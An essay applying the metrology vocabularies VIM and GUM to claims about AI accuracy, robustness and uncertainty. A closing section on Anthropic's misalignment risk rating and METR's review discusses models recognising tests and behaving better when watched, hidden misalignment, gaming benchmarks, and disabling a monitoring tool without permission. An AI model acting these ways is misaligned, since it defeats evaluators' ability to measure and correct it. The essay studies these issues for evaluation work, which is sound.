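# Making AI robustness, accuracy and reliability measurable: what the disputes over metrology's vocabulary teach

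## What a measurement vocabulary does, and the words AI standards share with it

Laws and technical standards call for AI systems to be accurate, robust and reliable. To show compliance, a developer may tell an auditor that "the system is robust and 95% accurate", but the auditor can do very little with that statement. The 95% could be the share of correct answers over all cases, or only over the cases that matter. (If 95 of 100 patients in a test are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" scores 95% without finding anyone who is ill.) The statement also leaves out the conditions (which inputs the developer used and what the system is supposed to be robust against) and the reference (who or what decided which answers were correct). It gives no uncertainty either, so the auditor cannot tell whether another test of the same kind would give 94% or 85%.

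Specialists in metrology, the science of measurement and its application, have spent decades working out how to make such sentences checkable, mostly for physical, chemical and medical measurements. Much of that work is in two documents, neither written with AI in mind. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM) defines the words people use to report a measurement. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) gives rules for assessing and stating how well a result is known.

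### The two guides and the committee behind them

The GUM began because laboratories had no agreed way of stating uncertainty. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), the highest authority in metrology, asked its bureau in Sèvres, the BIPM, to address the problem with the national laboratories. According to NIST, the US metrology institute, the request started with its director at the time, E. Ambler. The foreword to JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the GUM's current text, gives the rest of the history. The bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all of them wanted an international procedure, but they did not agree on which one. Experts from 11 laboratories then met and wrote a short recommendation, INC-1, in 1980. The CIPM approved it the next year and asked the International Organization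 for Standardization (ISO), which was closer to industry and commerce, to develop it into a full guide. The guide came out in 1993.

Its introduction justifies the effort on the grounds that, without some number for the quality of a result, users cannot compare results with one another or with the value in a specification. The second kind of comparison is most of what an auditor does.

Four organisations published the first edition of a common vocabulary for measurement in 1984. They were the BIPM, ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which deals with things like shop scales. Mari, in *Evolution of 30 years of the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM)*, explains why people who had measured things for millennia still needed one. Measurement was spreading from physics into medicine, psychology and economics,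 where specialists gave the same word different meanings. Measurement also has prestige, so people find "this is a measurement result" more persuasive than "this is an opinion", even when both come as numbers. Mari points out that calling an opinion a measure does not make it more objective. A score on an AI benchmark has the same prestige, whether or not anybody has done the work to justify it.

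The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) has been responsible for both documents since 1997. According to the foreword to OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), seven organisations founded it: the four above and the international unions for chemistry, physics and clinical chemistry. ILAC, which represents laboratory accreditors, joined in 2005. Working Group 1 maintains the GUM and Working Group 2 the VIM. Two of the eight members, ISO and the IEC, also publish the main AI terminology standards.

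The VIM has gone through three editions, with a fourth in draft:

| Edition | Year | Publisher | Chapters | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIM1 | 1984 | ISO | 6 | 138 |
| VIM2 | 1993 | ISO | 6 | 120 |
| VIM3 | 2008 (minor corrections 2012) | JCGM | 5 | 144 |
| VIM4 | draft put to the vote in 2026 | JCGM | 6 | 161 |

Working Group 2 presented a first draft of VIM4 at a webinar in May 2021, using its chair's slides, *Overview of JCGM, WG2 (VIM Committee), and VIM4 1CD* (Ehrlich, 2021). The draft text, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, went to the national standards bodies for a ballot that ran from 21 April to 14 July 2026. The GUM's 1993 text, by contrast, is still in force with corrections, and Working Group 1 has added further parts alongside it, including one on computer simulation of uncertainty (2008), one on deciding whether an item conforms to a requirement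 (2012) and a new general introduction (2023).

Both guides are recommendations that get their force from the standards that cite them. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records that, at the committee's January meeting, ISO reported 454 standards that refer to the VIM and 747 that refer to the GUM. The minutes also cover Working Group 1's November 2025 workshop on AI. Its participants came away wanting a shared AI terminology that both metrologists and AI specialists would recognise, which suggests that they did not think one existed yet.

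### Weighing a parcel

A parcel on a post-office scale is enough to explain the basic words. Suppose the display shows 2.043 kg.

In VIM3, the *measurand* is the quantity intended to be measured (Ehrlich, *Overview and Rationale of the 3rd Edition of the International Vocabulary*). Here it is the mass of the parcel, packed and taped, when the sender hands it over, not the mass of the contents alone or of the parcel plus the sleeve that the clerk has rested on the pan. Somebody has to decide this before the weighing, because the scale will give a number in each case.

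A *reference* is whatever the result is compared with. For the scale, it might be a metal weight certified as 2.000 kg. If an inspector puts the weight on the pan and the display shows 2.008 kg, the scale reads 8 g high near 2 kg. *Calibration* is finding this relation between what an instrument shows and values already known. Metrologists use a separate term, *adjustment*, for turning a screw until the scale reads correctly, which in everyday speech is often called "calibrating". After calibration, the inspector may leave the scale as it was and give the clerk a correction.

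Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, describe the thermocouple, a sensor that produces a voltage. An engineer can use the voltage to measure temperature only after calibrating the sensor against a set of known temperatures. High heat degrades the sensor and changes the relation between voltage and temperature, so the calibration eventually stops being valid. Their institute, the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), developed a thermocouple that contains a small metal ingot with a known melting point, which gives the device a fresh reference each time the ingot melts.

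Back at the counter, the clerk subtracts the 8 g and reports a *measured value* of 2.035 kg. The *error* of a measurement is the measured value minus a reference value. The inspector could calculate the error for the certified weight (8 g, before correction). The parcel needs weighing because nobody has a reference value for it, so nobody can calculate the error of its measured value.

*Measurement uncertainty* fills that gap. In VIM3 it is a number that describes the spread of values that could be attributed to the measurand, given the information used. Ehrlich also describes it more simply as how well the true value is believed to be known. The clerk might report 2.035 kg with a standard uncertainty (an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation) of 3 g. Part of this comes from the scale, whose readings vary slightly between weighings, and part from the certified weight, whose own value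 had to be measured. A tiny part comes from the parcel, because cardboard absorbs moisture from the air. "The mass of the parcel" is therefore not a single number down to the last microgram, however good the scale. Metrologists call this last part definitional uncertainty. It is negligible for parcels, but it may well be the largest part of the uncertainty for a phrase like "the robustness of the system".

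If postage goes up at 2 kg, the clerk can justifiably charge the higher rate, because the parcel is 35 g over the limit, more than ten times the standard uncertainty. If the corrected value had been 2.002 kg, the clerk could not have used the same scale to determine which side of the limit the parcel was on.

### Terms, concepts and things

Most of the disputes over the VIM depend on the distinction between a term, a concept and a thing. "Measurand" is a *term*, the idea of a quantity that somebody intends to measure is the *concept*, and the mass of a particular parcel is the *thing*. Mari draws the three as the corners of a triangle, after the linguists Ogden and Richards (1923). The term expresses the concept, the concept refers to things, and the term refers to things through the concept.

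Two terms can share a concept without harm, as the English "measurement" and the French "mesurage" do, but one term that covers several concepts causes trouble. Mari's example is "sensitivity", for which the IEC's vocabulary lists several distinct meanings. In medical testing, the word has yet another meaning, the share of ill people whom a test detects. "Calibration" also has more than one meaning. In machine learning, a classifier is well calibrated if the cases to which it gives an 80% probability turn out as predicted about 80% of the time. This is a good concept, and it resembles the inspector's check with the certified weight, but an auditor who asks for "evidence of calibration" could receive evidence of either.

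The VIM distinguishes terms from concepts by putting double quotation marks around terms and single ones around concepts. The third edition also changed the title to reflect this distinction, from a vocabulary of "basic and general terms" to one of "basic and general concepts and associated terms".

The distinction helps identify what people are arguing about. If they disagree only about the term, they can simply choose one. A disagreement about the concept matters more because it affects which results count as instances of it, and people can miss a change in the concept when the word stays the same. The definition of "quantity" changed so much between editions of the VIM that Mari suggests one might write "VIM1-quantity" and "VIM3-quantity" and treat them as different concepts. Sometimes people disagree about whether the concept refers to any one thing, which no definition can settle. Two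 laboratories could agree word for word on what "robustness" means, then test one system against blurred images and another against deliberate attacks, and find that the two results are almost unrelated.

Each VIM definition names a broader concept and then states what distinguishes the narrower one. Measurement, for instance, is a *process* (the broader concept) of experimentally obtaining values that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity. Under the editors' substitution rule, a reader must also be able to replace any defined term with its definition, wherever it occurs, without contradiction or circularity. These substitutions have to end somewhere, and in VIM3 they end at a short list of words that the editors deliberately left undefined, such as "system", "property" and "experiment".

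The substitution rule is also a quick way to test definitions in other documents. Suppose a document defines a robust system as one that keeps up its performance when conditions change. To use that definition in place of "robust", a reader needs to know what "performance" means, which "conditions" count, and how much they change. If the document defines neither term, the substitution replaces one undefined word with two.

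Any such vocabulary is limited, though, in how far it can change what people mean by a word. VIM definitions are meant to be descriptive, sharpening a meaning that readers already have. Mari imagines attaching the definition of measurement to a nonsense word, and a reader objecting that it obviously describes measurement. A committee that defines "accuracy" or "reliability" is in the same position. Engineers already have a meaning for each word, and if the new definition differs too much from it, they will probably keep the old meaning when they use the term.

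### The AI system as object and as instrument

The post-office scale was the object under study when the inspector calibrated it and the measuring instrument when it was used at the counter. AI systems also fill both roles, and the words "accuracy" and "uncertainty" mean different things in each.

A tester may want to know how often a program that reads medical scans misses a tumour. The measurand is then a property of the program, its failure rate on a stated kind of scan, and the measuring equipment consists of the test scans, the correct answers and the scoring rule. When the program reads a patient's scan in the clinic and reports a tumour 14 mm across, the measurand is a property of the patient, and the program is part of the measuring equipment.

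Adel and colleagues write mainly about AI as an instrument. In ordinary metrology, a *measurement model*, usually an equation from physics, turns the inputs into a result. In their account, a trained machine-learning model replaces the equation, though it generally has no straightforward physical interpretation. NPL's thermocouple is an example. To use the ingot as a reference, people have to identify when it starts to melt, which until recently they did by eye from the temperature curve. The group built an algorithm that finds this moment and attaches an uncertainty to it.

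When the object being measured is the program, "95% accurate" is the measured value, and the uncertainty is in that 95%. Suppose the tester drew 1,000 scans at random and the program got 950 right. The standard uncertainty from sampling alone is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. With 100,000 scans, it would fall to about 0.07 percentage points.

When the program is treated as a measuring instrument, accuracy means how close its readings come to the right values, and each reading has an uncertainty, such as 14 mm give or take 2. Testing on more scans gives a more exact estimate of this uncertainty but does not reduce it. Adel and colleagues divide the uncertainty into a part that comes from the input data, such as a blurred scan, and a part that comes from the model. They argue that the model's part is often larger in machine learning than with equations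 from physics.

So a developer can know very precisely that a program reads scans badly. The opposite happens too: a program may read well while its developer has tested it on forty scans and can hardly prove it. The two roles do connect. The spread of errors in a test is good evidence about the uncertainty of the next reading, as long as the next scan resembles the test scans, much as the inspector's 8 g is only good for a scale that nobody has since dropped. (If the program answers "malignant" or "benign" in place of a length, it reports a category, and metrologists disagree about whether finding a category is measurement at all.)

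### The AI documents and their words

The AI vocabulary discussed here comes mainly from four documents or families of documents. The EU AI Act (2024), the European Union's general law on AI, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is the basic terminology standard. ISO/IEC 25059 sets out a quality model, which is a structured list of characteristics for judging an AI system. The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with assessing the robustness of neural networks.

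The introduction to ISO/IEC 22989 lists robustness, reliability and accuracy among the properties by which buyers should be able to compare products. The standard's chapter on trustworthiness has headings for robustness and reliability but not for accuracy. The standard has no normative references (other documents that a user must apply along with it), so nothing formally ties its terms to the VIM's.

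The VIM4 draft that ISO/IEC circulated shows almost the reverse pattern. It has entries for accuracy, trueness, precision and error. It also has one for bias, which it treats as a matter of systematic error, whereas the AI standard puts bias and fairness under one heading. Both documents include "validation", a word machine-learning engineers also use for the data on which they tune a model. The draft has no entry for robustness or reliability, but it includes smaller concepts from which one could try to build them: influence quantity, rated operating conditions, stability, drift, repeatability and reproducibility.

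## Deciding whether the word names something measurable

Before testing an AI system for a property, a tester needs to know which comparisons the property allows, because these determine which arithmetic is valid on the results. For mass, we can say that two parcels weigh the same, or that one is heavier, 300 g heavier or twice as heavy, so a postal clerk can subtract a correction, average several weighings and charge by the kilogram. Many properties named in AI requirements allow fewer comparisons. People may agree that two chatbot answers are both harmful, or that one is worse than the other, without knowing what "twice as harmful" would mean.

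The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted properties in this way into four scales, and metrologists still use his scheme. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, list the kinds of average that suit each scale. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, adds the changes to the numbers that leave their meaning intact, with examples from AI. Put together, they give this table:

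| Scale | Comparisons | Harmless changes to the numbers | Averages | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any one-to-one relabelling | most common value (mode) | blood group | type of model architecture |
| Ordinal | also more or less | any relabelling that keeps the order | also the median | stage of cancer | rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | also differences | a new unit and a new zero point | also the mean | calendar year | capability score from a statistical model of test answers |
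| Ratio | also ratios | a new unit | also the mean | mass | energy used in training |

The third column gives a simple way to check a conclusion. Converting every mass from kilograms to pounds changes the numbers but not the conclusions, because the heavier parcel is still heavier by the same proportion. If a harmless change reverses a conclusion, the tester was not justified in drawing it.

Even a ranking needs evidence. Suppose systems A, B and C are tested on three tasks. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C on the first task, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. A then beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A leaderboard can still rank the systems by averaging their scores, but weighting the tasks differently could change the ranking. Perrier lists such cases among the reasons a single scale of AI capability may not exist.

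### How the VIM's definition of a quantity changed

The VIM's editors tried two other definitions of "quantity" before arriving at one based on comparisons. VIM1 and VIM2 defined a quantity as an attribute of a phenomenon, body or substance that can be distinguished qualitatively and determined quantitatively. In JCGM's *Significant changes of the VIM4 with respect to the VIM3* (2021), Working Group 2 called this definition circular because it uses "quantitatively" to explain "quantity". Someone asking whether robustness is a quantity would learn only that it is one if it can be determined quantitatively.

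VIM3 avoided the circular definition by introducing the word "magnitude". It defined a quantity as a property with a magnitude that people can express as a number and a reference (for the parcel, 2.035 and the kilogram), and a nominal property as one with no magnitude. It also admitted *ordinal quantities*, which people can rank by magnitude but cannot add or subtract. Its examples include the octane number of petrol and a patient's own rating of abdominal pain from zero to five. Under VIM3, asking a patient for a pain score therefore counts as measurement, but finding a blood group in a laboratory does not.

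The editors never defined "magnitude", and the working group found three problems with it. Readers could not tell whether mass in general has a magnitude or only the mass of a particular object. An older tradition also treats a magnitude as a quantity that varies continuously, so it makes little sense to say that a quantity has one. And the word is hard to translate. The official French text of VIM3 replaces it with the French for "quantitatively", which makes the definition circular again.

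In their 2021 draft, the editors dropped "magnitude" and classified properties by the comparisons they allow. A property is a quantity if people can compare cases of it by ratio, or at least by order. It is an ordinal quantity if they can compare cases by order but not by ratio, and a nominal property if they can only call cases the same or different. This wording had no obvious place for calendar years, where differences make sense but ratios do not. The 2026 draft has separate entries for ratio quantities and interval quantities.

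An AI tester can apply this definition directly by asking two reviewers which of two answers is more harmful and checking whether they agree. This can be done in an afternoon, without first settling the theoretical question of whether harmfulness has a magnitude.

The editors reconsidered whether ordinal properties should count as quantities, given that differences and ratios mean nothing for them. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC's 2026 draft, they decided to change as little as possible, so ordinal properties remain quantities and people still measure them. The vocabulary's main division is therefore between properties that people can rank and those they cannot. For someone testing AI, the division between ordinal and interval properties probably matters more, because the mean is not usable for ordinal properties.

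### The dispute over labels

VIM3 restricts measurement to quantities, and a note to the definition excludes nominal properties. According to another note, under "reference material", one can *examine* a nominal property and attach an uncertainty to its value, but that uncertainty is not a measurement uncertainty. VIM3 has no entry for examination.

The VIM4 draft has a chapter on the subject, with 20 entries. Most of them come from a 2017 vocabulary for clinical laboratories, and they largely mirror the terms for measurement, for example "examinand" for "measurand" and "examination procedure" for "measurement procedure". The working group's replies to comments on an earlier draft (JCGM, 2023) record two opposing kinds of objection.

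Some commenters, writing through ISO, wanted to treat nominal properties like any others. One proposed adding "same or different" to the comparisons that make something a quantity, which would make the new chapter unnecessary. Another pointed out that chemists and biologists already talk about qualitative measurement and understand one another, and added that identifying a substance takes quantitative measurements, which a specialist then interprets. (An AI classifier works in much the same way. It usually calculates a number for each possible label and picks the label with the highest number.) The working group replied that a "nominal quantity" would go against a century of usage and treat "quantity" as if it meant "property". It considered whether "measurement" should cover nominal properties to be a strategic question, and it had decided with the JCGM on a separate chapter.

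Germany's national metrology institute, the PTB, wanted the chapter removed for the opposite reason. It argued that examination is not measurement and so has no place in a vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement. ILAC, the accreditors' body, also wanted the chapter removed because it thought the work immature and doubted that people outside metrology would adopt the terms. It also warned that "examination" already has a meaning in the standard for medical laboratories, where it can include measurements. The group gave them much the same answer about strategy. It also turned down a request to replace "examination" with "classification", but agreed to admit "classification" as an alternative term, which should help AI engineers, who already use that word.

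The JCGM later consulted its member organisations about the definition of measurement and kept the old one for VIM4, adding notes on the growing importance of nominal properties. Usage still varies. Bilson and colleagues cite publications from NIST that use "measurement" for both quantities and nominal properties, and one from New Zealand's measurement laboratory that argues for doing so.

Much of this disagreement is about a term. Nearly everyone who wants nominal properties in the vocabulary, under either name, wants a stated procedure, a reference and some expression of doubt. But the choice of term can have practical effects. If a contract requires a "measurement uncertainty" for every output of an AI system, a supplier whose system outputs labels could argue from VIM3 that the clause does not apply. Whoever drafts the contract can prevent this by writing the clause to cover examined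 values as well as measured ones.

The objection that labels are not quantities is also only a limited problem for AI testing, because people can count labels. If reviewers look at 10,000 answers and mark 120 as harmful, the harmful share is 1.2%. That share is a ratio quantity, since a system with a share of 0.6% produces harmful answers half as often. In the VIM4 draft, counts and shares of this kind are "quantities with the unit one". So a tester *examines* each answer and *measures* the share, and any doubt about the labels also applies to the share.

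### Why averaging grades misleads

Counting labels gives a trivial insult the same weight as instructions for a bomb. Developers therefore often ask reviewers to grade severity, say from 1 (trivial) to 4 (severe), and then average the grades.

Suppose system A gives two harmful answers, graded 1 and 4, and system B gives two that are both graded 3. A's mean is 2.5 and B's is 3, so B looks worse. Renaming grade 4 as grade 10 doesn't change the reviewers' ranking of the answers, because 10 is still the highest grade. But it raises A's mean to 5.5 while B's stays at 3, so A now looks worse.

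Taking the mean of the labels 1 to 4 assumes that the step from "trivial" to the next grade equals the step up to "severe", which nobody has established. Bilson and colleagues make the same point about cancer stages, where the difference in severity between I and II is not the same as between III and IV.

The tester can report how many answers fall at or above each grade. Half of A's answers and all of B's are at grade 3 or higher, while half of A's and none of B's reach grade 4. These figures stay the same if the grades are renamed in the same order. People must still decide how many grade 3 answers are as bad as one grade 4 answer, which is a value judgement they can debate openly. They don't need to decide this if one system has at least as large a share of its answers as the other at or above every grade, and a larger share for at least one grade. That system is worse under any numbering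 that keeps the grades in order.

A tester who wants to keep the mean can ask the reviewers for more than a ranking, such as an estimate of what the damage from each answer would cost in money. These estimates may be poor, but their mean is still an estimate of the average cost per answer.

### Stating how uncertain a label is

The scale's reading of 2.035 kg had a standard uncertainty of 3 g. A label such as "harmful" can't have a plus-or-minus uncertainty, because labels have no distances between them.

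In 2023 the VIM's editors thought the meaning of uncertainty for nominal properties was still unsettled. In its place, their draft defined "reliability" as the probability that the examined value is the same as a reference value. In their replies to comments, they also accepted "examination accuracy" as another name for it. For a while, the draft therefore gave one concept two names that AI standards list as separate properties. Commenters objected that reliability is not the probability of being right. IUPAC, the chemists' union, added that most items under test have no reference value to compare with. It also criticised an example that estimated the probability from five examinations, because it calculated that the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.96. The 2026 draft has an entry for "examination uncertainty" and no entry headed "reliability".

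Bilson and colleagues at NPL proposed an approach for machine-learning classifiers in which the classifier gives a probability for every possible label instead of a single label. These probabilities express uncertainty about the label, just as the usual bell curve around a measured value expresses uncertainty about a quantity. A single number can then summarise how spread out the probabilities are.

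A program that sorts abusive messages into six categories might give one message a 50% probability of being "fraud" and 10% for each of the other five categories. It might give another message 50% for "fraud", 46% for "blackmail" and 1% for each of the other four. The program labels both messages "fraud" with the same *confidence*, which is the probability of the most likely label, but it has almost narrowed the second message down to two categories.

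Bilson and colleagues set conditions for a summary of uncertainty. It must never be negative. It must be zero when one label has all the probability, and at its highest when all labels are equally likely. They also rescale each summary so that the highest value is 1. Several formulas meet these conditions and give different answers. The table shows three of them, where K is the number of labels and p is the probability of each:

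| Summary | Formula | Two labels: 75%, 25% | Six labels: 50%, five at 10% | Six labels: 50%, 46%, four at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | sum of −p × log p, with logarithms to base K | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Wilcox's variation ratio | 1 − (K × largest p − 1) / (K − 1) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coefficient of nominal variation | 1 − √[(K × sum of p² − 1) / (K − 1)] | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

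Entropy is the usual choice in machine learning. The variation ratio depends only on the probability of the most likely label, so it gives the two abusive messages the same score. The other two formulas measure the spread over all the labels, so they give the second message a lower uncertainty, even though "fraud" stands out more clearly in the first. An auditor who reads "uncertainty 0.5" therefore needs to know which formula the developer used.

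Bilson and colleagues recommend passing on all the probabilities when the labels will be used in a further calculation, because nobody can recover the probabilities from the summary. For example, if 100 messages each have a 30% probability of being harmful, a program that reports only the most likely label will call them all harmless. About 30 of them are harmful if the probabilities are right.

Whether the probabilities are right is a separate matter, and one of the case studies in the same paper shows how quickly they can go wrong. The group trained a classifier to recognise forest, cropland, grassland and settlements in satellite images of a 20 km square in Scotland, using a tenth of the available data from 2020. On the rest of the 2020 data, it got 1.2% of the labels wrong. On images from 2021, it got 5.7% wrong, which still sounds respectable. But the group also scored the probabilities,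 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than quoting how common each type of land is. That score went from 0.08 to 0.57, so the probabilities had lost about half their value in a year. (The test was also a fairly easy one. It used only pixels whose type had stayed the same for three years and which an earlier automatic map had labelled with over 95% probability.)

### Words with no agreed definition

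Someone can check land cover in Scotland by going there. Most people will agree on whether most messages are fraudulent once they know the facts. It is much harder to say what would settle whether a model is honest, or whether it is *misaligned*, meaning roughly that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

In *Framing Issues of Measurement in AI*, Mari (2026) asks whether people know what they want to measure in any such evaluation, and whether they know how to measure it. He sorts AI systems into three classes by how well people can answer these two questions.

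Class A contains traditional machine learning, such as spam filters and programs that read handwriting. The measurand is well defined and correct labels exist. The remaining problems are familiar. The world may change after training, or the training examples may not represent the cases the system will meet. Mari compares the second problem to calibrating an instrument with the wrong standards. He considers measurement for this class solved, or at least well understood.

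Class B contains generative systems that answer one request at a time, for example by translating or summarising a text. People can disagree about which of two translations is better, and they may share no criterion for settling it. BLEU, a common score for translations, is based on the assumption that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional's, although two professionals may translate the same sentence quite differently. Mari calls measurement for this class hard and only partially solved.

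Class C contains systems that hold conversations, where the quality of an answer depends on everything that came before. Mari calls measuring such systems a very hard, unsolved problem, and says the same question is open for chatbots that use tools or work with one another. On LMArena, a popular chatbot ranking, people choose between two answers, and their votes are turned into ratings with the Elo system from chess. The resulting order is usable, but it reflects voters' preferences, and they may well prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know".

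The classes are a good first guide, but they sort systems, and the difficulty of a measurement often depends on the property being measured. It is fairly easy to measure how much electricity a chatbot uses per answer, or how often its code passes a fixed set of tests, even though the chatbot belongs to class C. Mari's examples for class A include sentiment analysis, where the program decides whether a review is positive or negative, yet people often disagree about sarcastic reviews. An auditor would do better to ask Mari's two questions about each combination of system and property.

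Psychologists have long worked with properties that nobody can observe directly, such as honesty, intelligence and extraversion, by inferring them from patterns of answers. In their field, *psychometrics*, such a property is called a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of that construct.

Honesty needs this kind of evidence because a model that gives a false answer on a quiz may be lying or may simply not know. A score that counts false answers therefore mixes honesty with knowledge, and a larger model could look more honest just because it knows more. To separate the two, a tester might first ask the question neutrally, several times and in different words, to find out what answer the model normally gives, and then ask again in a situation that rewards a different answer. The score would also need to agree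 with other ways of testing honesty, differ from scores for general knowledge, and predict what the model does outside the test. A score that fails any of these checks probably doesn't measure honesty.

Psychometrics also offers a way to turn right and wrong answers into a scale with meaningful differences. In the *Rasch model*, each person (or AI system) has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, δ. The probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it depends only on the difference between the two. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 95% at three units above, and 98% at four. On this scale, a rise from 95% to 98% is therefore as large a gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 73%. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability. The share of correct answers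 is still a valid ratio quantity for how often the system is right on those questions, but it is a poor scale for ability.

In the 2023 comments on VIM4, one contributor recommended this step, and another complained that the draft ignored decades of psychometric work on properties that people perceive or judge. The working group left both matters for a possible VIM5, so in the next few years the VIM will be of little help in deciding whether an AI system's honesty can be measured.

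The Rasch model requires questions that are hard for one system to be hard for the others too, but AI systems sometimes fail on things that people or other AI systems find easy. A good fit also does not establish what θ represents. A set of questions about honesty could fit the model closely even if θ measured how well each system guesses what the tester wants to hear.

Perrier argues that AI needs a measurement theory that joins psychometrics with metrology, because neither covers all of an AI system. Metrologists already know how to measure the electricity that the hardware uses, but a claim that a model schemes against its users is closer to a claim about personality. Perrier would add the *representational theory of measurement*, which treats measuring as assigning numbers to things in a way that preserves the relations between those things. Numbers can represent "at least as capable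 as" if it orders AI systems consistently, but not if the systems beat one another in a circle, as A, B and C did on their three tasks.

Perrier would have anyone who makes a measurement claim state what they compared, what kind of numbers they used, the rule that assigns the numbers, and which changes to the numbers would preserve their meaning. For severity grades, a developer would have to give the last item as "any change that keeps the order", which would make it hard to justify taking a mean.

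Perrier's paper is an outline, and it acknowledges that strict axioms may be too rigid for such complex systems, which can change during use and which companies often do not let outsiders inspect. The declaration would catch bad arithmetic but would not define misalignment, so two developers could fill it in correctly for two quite different properties and call both "misalignment".

### Anthropic's "low" risk from misalignment

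A recent assessment shows how far these ideas apply to a word of this kind. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document by the security blog ai.rud.is.

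METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the claim in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

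The rating is ordinal. "Low" is higher than "very low", but nobody can say by how much, or whether the step from "low" to the next grade is larger than the step from "very low" to "low". The risk behind the rating is in principle a probability, which is a ratio quantity, but nobody has a record of past catastrophes from which to estimate it.

Anthropic therefore argues for the rating through a chain of claims. It separates known misalignment from unknown misalignment, and misalignment that affects a model everywhere from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. This improves on a single word because a critic can accept one claim and attack another. But the claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and combining them takes numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means a 5% chance that the problem exists and "somewhat likely"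 means a 60% chance that it is mitigated. The chance that the problem exists and nothing stops it is then 5% of 40%, or 2%. If the phrases mean 1% and 75%, the chance is 0.25%. Two readers who agree with every phrase could still differ by a factor of eight in their estimates of the risk.

The reviewers' doubt about detecting a higher risk is more serious. A scale that shows 2 kg for every parcel will sometimes be correct, but it does not measure mass. Chemists guard against this by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and checking that their method detects it. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's argument is its experience with training processes that it designed to be adversarial. Anthropic concludes from this experience that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Such checks are valuable if the misalignment that researchers build on purpose resembles the kind that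 might arise by accident, which is hard to establish.

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour particularly difficult to measure. In the 2023 comments on VIM4, IUPAC wanted to delete a note warning that the property which interacts with the examining equipment is not always the one people meant to examine. IUPAC argued that the two are the same in a properly designed test, but the working group kept the note. The warning seems to apply well to AI models. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary cases, recognises three-quarters of its tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. The tester will then find misbehaviour in 0.5% of tests. Running more tests will make that estimate more precise, but won't move it closer to 2%. If the tester knew how often the model recognised a test, they could correct for it, much as the clerk subtracted 8 g. But Anthropic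 lists as a limitation of its own assessment that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

The same problem weakens the usual evidence for construct validity, which is agreement between independent methods. Anthropic supports its claim about severe hidden misalignment with several lines of argument, including experience with earlier models, the way it trained the current ones, and direct tests of their behaviour. But if several of these methods depend on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere, a failure of that assumption could bias the results of all of them in the same direction. METR (2025) raised a related concern about an earlier Anthropic report, that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of misaligned reasoning without the evaluations making it obvious. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

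In both reviews, much of the reassurance came from the models' limited capabilities. Capability is easier to measure than misalignment because a tester can usually check whether a model completed a task. Limited capability is reasonable evidence about risk, since it limits the harm a model can do, but this evidence will weaken as models improve. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

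In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, reached a similar view of the whole field. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to do well on benchmarks. She thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should focus for now on producing and publishing evidence.

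This is probably the right order of work for "misalignment" in general. A developer who wants a claim that an auditor can check today will have to pick a narrower behaviour, such as switching off a monitoring tool without permission during a stated kind of programming task. Reviewers can label each case, and a tester can count the labels to find how often the model does it. Critics can then argue about whether that specific behaviour is a fair stand-in for misalignment.

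## Writing the measurand: robustness

Once a developer has picked something that people can count or rank, someone has to write down exactly what the measurand is, and for robustness this takes most of the effort. The VIM's editors have changed their definition of "measurand", and the change is directly relevant to how companies report AI benchmarks.

### What the instrument meets and what the tester means

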